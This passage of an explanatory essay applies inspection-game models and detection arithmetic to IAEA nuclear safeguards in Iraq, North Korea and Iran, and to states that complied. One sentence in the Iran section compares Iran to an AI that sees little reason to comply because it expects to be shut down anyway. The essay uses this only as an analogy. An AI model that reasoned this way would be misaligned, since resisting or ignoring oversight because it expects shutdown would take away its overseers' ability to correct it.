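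The best-known evidence that threats can work comes from a single case, involving China. In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, the two countries' presidents agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Chinese break-ins at American companies became less frequent. China had far more to lose than North Korea because it sold so much to the United States, which fits the idea that a penalty works only if the attacker still has something to lose. But the decline had begun about a year before the agreement, and some hackers may have become better at hiding, so the threat of sanctions is only one plausible explanation.

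Known attacks are also a biased sample. News reports give only a number for the 57 threats Binance blocked, while the attack that succeeded has a detailed history, so failed attempts are easy to overlook. Leaving them out makes defences look weaker than they are, while undetected attacks make defences look stronger. As with Bitcoin, attacks that a government planned and then dropped leave almost nothing to count. American agencies and companies made many of the attributions, and they may be slower to accuse friendly governments.

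These cases therefore show that threats sometimes fail, but they are not enough to estimate how often threats succeed. That would require records of both states that behaved and states that didn't. Collecting such records is more realistic where inspectors visit on a regular schedule, as they do at nuclear sites.

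## Nuclear inspections as audits of states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has audited states for more than half a century. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and to let the agency check its nuclear material. A government that breaks this promise usually wants military power. The gain, g, therefore has no market price, and the government may spend far more to get it than a thief would.

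### What the inspectors try to detect

Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA plans around the amount a bomb would need, which it calls a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, from the 0.7% found in nature. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20% uranium-235.

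The agency also wants to detect a theft of material before the state has a bomb. It estimates how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into metal bomb parts, assuming that everything else is already built and tested.

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
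| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months |

Planners then choose how likely the inspectors should be to detect the theft of one significant quantity in a given period. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium, so a state has to empty eight of them to make a bomb. If inspectors pick cans at random, the number they must check is roughly

n = N(1 − (1 − q)^(1/d))

where N is the number of cans, d the number emptied and q the chance of detection. A 90% chance requires 50 checks and a 50% chance requires 17. An insurer that audited a quarter of its claims would catch only a quarter of the false ones, but these inspectors check a quarter of the cans and nearly always catch the thief, because finding one empty can out of eight is enough. The state could instead take 40 grams from every can, so inspectors also need to measure some cans precisely.

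### What the models assume about the state

Game theorists built some inspection games for nuclear inspections. In one of von Stengel's examples, a state steals nuclear material in instalments, and the last is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule is the same however much the state values each instalment, which would be useful because nobody can measure how badly a government wants a bomb. But this result depends on the penalty rising in proportion to the value of the theft, and real sanctions don't work that way.

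The game also ends when the inspector detects a theft, because a known violator would face much tighter surveillance. In von Stengel's non-zero-sum version of the model, a detected theft leaves both sides worse off than compliance would have.

The agency's own definitions are similar. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes one that assumes a state will seek "minimal risk of discovery" until it has made at least one bomb. In its glossary, the agency expects better detection to deter more, although it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". None of this describes a government that would rather be caught than give up its programme. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) cites "perceived failures" of the treaty system in Iraq and North Korea as a challenge for the models.

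### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. In the 1980s, inspectors went about twice a year to its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and found none missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for years. Much of the work was at sites Iraq had never declared. Some was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections didn't cover.

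A state can choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 90% of thefts from declared sites but only 5% of secret plants, a state able to build a secret plant faces a 5% risk of being caught. Detecting 99% of thefts would not change that risk, but detecting 10% of secret plants would double it.

The inspections of declared fuel still had some value, because Iraq had to develop its own enrichment plants instead of using material it already had. This took years and thousands of workers, and Iraq had no bomb by 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it prepared instead to build one bomb from the inspected fuel between two visits. Inspectors would have noticed at their next visit, perhaps too late, but the Gulf War stopped the project.

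An audit can also be accurate about everything it covers and still miss a state's nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. None of the three has joined the treaty, and the agency inspects only particular items in these countries. It concluded that all of these items stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

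### The Additional Protocol

After undeclared sites were discovered, the agency began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that accept it must report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

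The protocol soon brought new information to light. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier without telling the agency. This was far too little for a bomb, but inspections of declared material had missed it. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used the protocol to take samples at undeclared sites in Iran and found traces of uranium. Foreign intelligence had helped point them to these sites, and the protocol let them test the suspicion.

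It also lets the agency spend less effort on states it trusts. If a state has accepted the protocol and years of evidence show no undeclared activity, the agency can reduce routine checks at some facilities. This gives states a small reward for good behaviour, which the fines in the insurance example did not.

The IAEA has counted 136 states with the Additional Protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. But a state with something to hide can refuse it. Libya was secretly buying enrichment equipment until 2003 and hadn't accepted the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

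### North Korea and the price of being caught

North Korea let inspectors in during 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so chemists can work out when it was last purified. The inspectors' samples pointed to separations in at least three years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

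Detection had worked within months of the first inspection. The agency asked to see two sites where it suspected that North Korea stored waste from the extra plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, and the following year agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

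The insurance model assumes that someone who is caught loses the takings. An insurer can refuse to pay a false claim, but nobody took North Korea's plutonium away. If a state can keep the bomb after detection, its expected gain is

U = g − qF − c

Detection now deters the state only through the penalty F. Even if inspectors were certain to catch it, the state would go ahead whenever g was greater than F + c. Suppose a government values a bomb at 100 (g), expects penalties worth 60 (F) and has to spend 10 (c). It would still come out 30 ahead under perfect inspection, so improving the laboratory that analyses the samples would not deter it.

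The available penalties were weak. A military attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire, and China opposed heavy sanctions. Detection did help to bring about the 1994 deal, which froze plutonium production for eight years. In von Stengel's model, a detected violator comes under closer watch, but North Korea eventually expelled the inspectors. They returned in 2007, and it expelled them again in 2009. North Korea had already learned that it could survive being caught by the time it profited from cryptocurrency theft.

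### Iran under attack

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's 35-country board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks later that month.

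According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the two sides agreed on steps for resuming inspections. WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities. But Iran kept them out of the bombed ones and cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped once more. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

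Before the first attack, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and the agency didn't know where it was. The agency also still didn't know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether the plant held nuclear material.

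In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, defends his country's position. He argues that no country can give inspectors access to sites under attack, that the agency left first, and that treaty law excuses obligations that war has made impossible to meet. He adds that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even one gram" in Iran.

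Danger clearly explains why inspections stopped during the bombing, but it is a weaker explanation for the months between attacks. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June 2026, although the attacks that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from its reactor. In February, the agency had also offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. Iran has not supplied a written account of what happened to its uranium, although doing so would not require a visit to any bombed site.

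Information may be the greater danger for Iran. An honest insurance customer loses little by showing an auditor the damaged car, but an honest report on where Iran's surviving uranium is would help anyone planning another attack. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran complained to the agency and stressed that inspectors must keep what they learn confidential.

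Iran also has reason to expect punishment whatever it does. In 2018, the United States left an earlier nuclear deal and restored sanctions, although the agency had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Like an AI that expects to be shut down anyway, a government in this position has little to gain by complying. But this does not prove that fear is Iran's real motive, because a government hiding uranium to build a bomb would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out.

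The one penalty the board controlled directly was a report to the UN Security Council. It repeatedly delayed this step to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board reported Iran on September 9, 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn highly enriched uranium compounds into bomb parts in one to three weeks.

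Waiting may have been sensible if it kept a settlement possible. The agency's chief said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran in June included access for inspectors, but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied any plan to grant it (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The referral hasn't restored access either. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring couldn't proceed while it was under threat, and its members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

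### States that kept their promise

These three cases attract attention because they went wrong. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The agency applies safeguards in about 190 states, but only a handful are known to have run secret weapons programmes while in the treaty.

It is hard to say how much of this record is due to inspections, because many states never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's. The Danish tax office could leave half of its taxpayers unaudited and compare the results, but nobody can run that experiment on governments.

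Taiwan and South Korea worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped largely because the United States threatened to withdraw support they depended on. As their ally, the United States could withdraw it without a war or a Security Council vote. If they complied, they kept American protection. Inspections helped by making it harder to restart in secret.

Inspections can also reduce a government's desire for a bomb. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, each had enrichment programmes that outsiders couldn't inspect. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Relations had already improved by then, so inspections don't explain the whole change, but they let each government see that its neighbour wasn't building a bomb it would need to match.

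South Africa wanted outsiders to believe that it had given up its nuclear weapons. It dismantled six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed them two years later. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that it was hiding any. They could do this because South Africa opened its records and let them visit sites it hadn't declared. Iraq allowed this only after losing the 1991 Gulf War.
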